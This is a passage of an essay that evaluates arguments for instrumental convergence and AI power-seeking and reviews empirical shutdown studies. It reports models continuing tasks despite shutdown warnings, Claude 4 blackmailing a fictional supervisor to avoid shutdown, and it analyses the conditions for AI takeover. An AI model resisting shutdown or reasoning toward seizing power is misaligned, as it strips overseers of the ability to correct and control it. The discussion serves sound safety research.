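Thorstad also argues that the count depends on how we describe shutdown. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of four harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. There are now six end states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is in Dreamland in four cases out of six. The argument that most agents avoid shutdown now implies that most agents would enter Dreamland.

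A defender could accept this conclusion, but then we could easily remove the danger by offering AI systems a large enough Dreamland. The more natural response is that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are nearly the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this response but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If four states can count as one because the agent sees no important difference between them, we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states in a diagram.

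The defender can recover part of the argument by assuming that the agent's goal concerns the outside world. Such an agent would be indifferent between all the states of Dreamland, as it would between different ways of being switched off. Staying on would let it bring about outcomes whose differences matter to it, so the original count would be closer to the truth. The assumption is plausible, since people mostly build AI systems to do things in the world. But it concerns the content of the agent's goals, and someone who knows that much may know more, such as whether the goals include doing what people ask.

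### Ignorance about training

Thorstad's deeper objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so facts about what it would do if someone shuffled them are "motivationally inert". The theorem might still matter if an agent has goals that lead it to accept shutdown only by luck, and slightly different training could easily have given it a shuffled version of them.

Thorstad doubts this and offers the analogy of a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, some crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values, compared with one of two before. Yet the longer list of possible crimes hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

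In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls the underlying problem "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. A result that ignores their choices shows at most that they should exercise some judgement. Choosing good rewards may be very hard, but that needs a separate argument.

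A defender's best reply is that the counting is meant to represent our ignorance of the goals that training produces, not to describe how training works. Developers choose the training rewards, but a system can do well on them for many different reasons, and its developers may be unable to tell which goals it has acquired. If we have no idea which of the shuffled goals we will get, we should assign them equal probabilities, and the count then becomes a prediction.

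This reply is sound, but it assumes that, as far as we know, each end state is about equally likely to be the best one. Suppose that training makes shutdown *w* times as likely to be best as any one of *n* alternatives. The probability that shutdown is best is then *w*/(*w* + *n*), so shutdown is more likely than not to be best only if *w* exceeds 2 when there are two alternatives, or a million when there are a million. A capable system could do a vast number of things if it stayed on, so this looks like a strong argument for expecting it to resist shutdown.

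However, the calculation assumes that *w* stays the same as the number of alternatives grows, as if training had to discourage each one separately. Thorstad's example suggests that one lesson can rule out many alternatives. Someone who has learned not to harm strangers rejects robbery, blackmail and murder together, and would reject a fourth crime without further lessons. If training can teach an AI system a similarly general rule, such as accepting correction from its operators, then *w* grows along with *n* and the number of alternatives hardly matters. But general rules can also do equally widespread harm. A system that learned to finish its task whatever happens would have a reason to avoid shutdown in almost every situation, regardless of how many end states we counted.

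## Do the claims hold for limited agents with several goals?

The agents in these models work out the consequences of every option without using any time or computing resources. Any system people can build has limited computation and incomplete knowledge, and it may have many goals. The pursuit claim could therefore hold for ideal agents but not for systems like these.

### Chess programs that never rebelled

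An early objection to Omohundro was that real chess programs don't copy themselves or gather resources, even though they have a simple goal and play better than any human. A critic in one online discussion argued that even infinite computing power wouldn't change this. Defenders answered that a chess program only searches through board positions and can't represent the computer it runs on, let alone an off switch. They expected the drives only in systems that model much more of the world.

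The reply is convincing, but it narrows the claim. Even an agent with great skill at reaching a goal will have the drives only if it knows about the means in question and chooses its actions by their consequences. Unlike chess programs, language models know what money and shutdown are, so chess programs are weak evidence about them. It is harder to tell whether language models choose their actions by the consequences.

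If advanced systems would maximise expected utility, as Omohundro assumes, the question of limited agents would be settled, but several philosophers doubt this premise. Tarsney grants it in his theorems but is sceptical that optimisation would eliminate all agents that don't maximise expected utility, and he refers to a critique by Adam Bales. Thorstad, also citing Bales (2025), notes that AI systems may not be well modelled as optimising goals at all. Even if the premise is true, it predicts little by itself, because an agent that always shuts down when asked could count as a maximiser if its utility function ranks histories in which it obeys above all others.

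### Plans that are good enough

Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that his results don't depend on agents being optimal. He considered a "satisficer", which picks at random among all plans whose expected utility passes some threshold. Suppose that the agent choosing between shutdown and the left and right rooms, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, accepts any end state worth at least 2. Shutdown is worth at least 2 in four of the six orderings, and in those the agent picks it half the time. If the orderings are equally likely, the agent shuts down with probability 1/3, the same as a maximiser.

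According to Turner, the important property is that the choice is "retargetable", meaning that whichever end state the agent picks, swapping the utilities of two end states can redirect it. This holds for any procedure that considers only expected utility, even one that picks the worst plan. Turner also extends the idea to bounded agents, which consider only the plans they know how to carry out. The result still applies if the plans that involve gaining power include relabelled copies of those that don't.

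Turner names exceptions that cover many actual AI systems. A system trained to imitate people tends to do what people do, regardless of the utilities. A system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) won't seek power in the real world if it never reaches or reasons about situations where it could.

Turner's satisficer is also peculiar, because it surveys every acceptable plan and treats them all alike. A bounded agent would more plausibly stop at the first acceptable plan it found. If it wanted a hundred paperclips, it would probably order them from a shop before it considered conquering a country. The result also counts goals in the same way as the 2021 theorem, so it faces the same objection that it ignores what designers choose.

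Turner later became more critical of his own approach. In an online exchange about the early theorems, another researcher objected that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation, so studying it reveals little about actual agents. An optimal human, for example, would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information. Turner at first defended optimal agents as a useful simplification, like a physicist's spherical cow. In a note added later, he wrote that the critic had been right and that not listening had been "a serious error". He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function, but the theorems can't establish whether training produces such agents.

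### Trading everything for power

Thorstad argues that even if an AI system plans and finds power useful, catastrophe doesn't follow, because an agent with several goals won't sacrifice all the others for power, just as most people who could use more money won't rob a bank. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) applies the argument to survival. Staying on may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together, which might include respect for what people want. Inferring the second from the first is even harder when the agent's own actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, since a catastrophe would set back many goals. Defenders of instrumental convergence therefore have to say what the agent's goals are and how it weighs them.

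A common answer is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals people don't want them to have. The misalignment would have to be severe, because, as Thorstad points out, a system that valued tea-drinking slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad describes two kinds that would be severe enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that the gains it could achieve outweigh that harm.

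Suppose an agent counts the harm from a takeover as a loss of 1,000, and the takeover would gain it 100 on its other goals. It has no reason to take over. It would have a reason if it counted the harm as a loss of only 50, or if extra resources kept adding to the gain until it reached 5,000. Swamping is therefore a danger mainly with open-ended goals.

Training can produce the wrong goals. In one case, developers rewarded a system for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts that such errors will occur and that developers may miss some, but finds no example close to the severity required. Many of the examples also involve very simple systems.

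Language models understand instructions much better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, as in a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

This is weak evidence about future systems. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026. Its answer to a hypothetical question also doesn't show how it would act. In a test by Anthropic that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to prevent a shutdown, although it could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong. A model's moral understanding makes it easier for people to tell it what they want, but doesn't guarantee that it will do what they want.

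### When takeover is easy

Defenders can grant that most agents wouldn't give up everything else for power, and reply that a superintelligence might gain it while giving up little. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an expected-utility maximiser, no position is better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good.

Whether an agent should seek power depends on what it can expect otherwise. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, and that a successful attempt to gain power leads to the best and a failed one to the worst. An agent that can expect 0.9 without seeking power should try only if its chance of success is above 90%, while an agent that can expect 0.3 should try if its chance is above 30%. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may have little predictive value in a world of many powerful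 agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. We could never be certain that such an agent would choose power. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power-seeking seems no more likely than an attraction to it, so power might still be the more likely choice. He adds that the exact probability may hardly matter, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

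Carlsmith returned to the subject in a 2025 essay, which concedes that some of his previous work had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". He now sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to seek power in the way that people fear:

- Agency: the AI acts on plans, sticks to them, and knows enough about the world to recognise that power would help.
- Motivation: it cares at least partly about the consequences of its actions, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
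- Incentives: its best plan for seizing power is better, by its own lights, than its best alternative.

Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet the first two conditions, or something close to them, by default. He is less sure about the third, which depends on how much the AI wants what power would bring, its chance of success, how bad failure would be, what it would have to do along the way, and how satisfied it would be otherwise. These factors are a fuller version of the comparison between *pB* − *C* and the agent's best alternative, so Carlsmith accepts much of what the critics asked for.

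The comparison becomes simpler if an AI could take over very easily in many different ways. It would then run little risk of failure and could avoid any method it objected to. It would only need to prefer the result of a takeover to its best alternative, so very weak instrumental convergence would be enough to motivate one. But if the AI objects to people losing control of their future, that objection applies to every successful takeover, whatever the method.

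Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if progress were very fast. Developers could use slightly weaker AIs to guard against it, and rival developers would have powerful systems too. He thinks it will be much harder to avoid a world in which human control depends partly on AI systems choosing not to seize power.

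Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI with perhaps millions of strange goals, none of which would be best served by people being happy and free. They describe it in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site that supplements their book about the dangers of superintelligence. Having several goals offers no protection here, because Thorstad's argument works only if at least one goal weighs heavily against harming people, and none of this AI's goals does. Some of them are also open-ended, so the AI always has a use for more resources and a reason to stop people from building a rival.

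The catastrophic pursuit claim is hard to reject given these premises, but it depends heavily on them. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a superintelligence could care deeply about people. They argue that current methods can produce an enormous variety of goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape. That is a reason for caution, but unpredictability alone doesn't show that concern for people would usually be missing or too weak.

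### One goal or many personas?

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a different picture of what training produces. In his summary of the usual argument, power helps with many training tasks, so a model learns to seek power in general and then treats the real world as one more task.

Amodei objects that this argument assumes a model pursues a single, narrow goal by whatever means work best. He reports that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more complex. Models acquire many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so it needn't work out its methods from the goal alone.

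The point about a single goal doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who imagine an AI with a great many goals. They disagree more deeply with Amodei about whether a model's goals will resemble human ones and whether it will pursue them by any effective means. In an online discussion of the essay, one critic argued that a system with no tendency to seek power would be too weak to do what people want from it, or would soon face a stronger rival that did seek power.

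Another participant replied that a programming agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program, and still just write the program. Training would have shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code gets written. This seems to describe much of what AI systems do now, but it is less clear that such habits would be enough for projects that take years and meet determined opposition.

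Amodei still considers misaligned AI a real risk, because models develop strange behaviours for many reasons and some of these behaviours could be persistent, coherent and destructive. A model might acquire a power-hungry personality from fiction. Such a model could cause a catastrophe even if power weren't useful for most goals, so refuting the convergence argument wouldn't rule this out.

### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

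Experiments can show whether current models try to keep running when shutdown would interrupt a task. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

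Clearer instructions reduced this. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling models to comply even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda had examined an earlier version of the experiment in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They counted a model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem, so even a brief look around the system was a failure. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

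| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if warned of one | 84% |
| That shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could matter for a system in constant use.

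Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than an innate survival drive. Gemini's written reasoning supports this conclusion, since it often mentions the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. But instrumental convergence doesn't require an innate drive. A model that avoids shutdown only until it finishes its task behaves as the hypothesis predicts for an agent with a limited task.

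One commenter on the post made a similar point, arguing that the models had merely prioritized explicit instructions over finishing the task. A member of the team replied that a goal that lasts only as long as a prompt and can be overridden by another instruction is much less worrying than one that persists across tasks.

The two studies therefore support a modest pursuit claim. Without clear instructions to the contrary, some capable models avoid shutdown when it would stop them from finishing a task. The studies provide almost no evidence for the catastrophic pursuit claim. As Thorstad notes, resistance in Schlatter's study caused no significant harm, the study used a single task, and most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from Grok 4. The models also gave up very little by resisting, and one added sentence often stopped them.

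### Following one model through training

If training a model to get results makes it seek power, signs of power-seeking should increase during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this in October on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released versions from many stages of training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards answers it can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

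Sixteen versions of the model responded to the same 76 written scenarios, on themes such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer showed instrumental convergence.

| Stage of training | Instrumental answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
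| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The overall fall is unlikely to be chance. Between the first and last versions, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental answers and three started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, although the researchers tested only its first and last versions. The peak is less certain because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final version.

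These results count against the simple view that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking. They don't test whether it does so when power helps to earn the reward, because solving a maths problem requires no extra resources or protection from shutdown. Alparslan and colleagues make this point too, and warn that the model may have become less likely to express such reasoning without losing the tendency behind it. The model also responded to the scenarios only in writing, with nothing real to gain or lose. Testing the catastrophic pursuit claim would require far more capable models, trained on long projects in which acquiring power would help.
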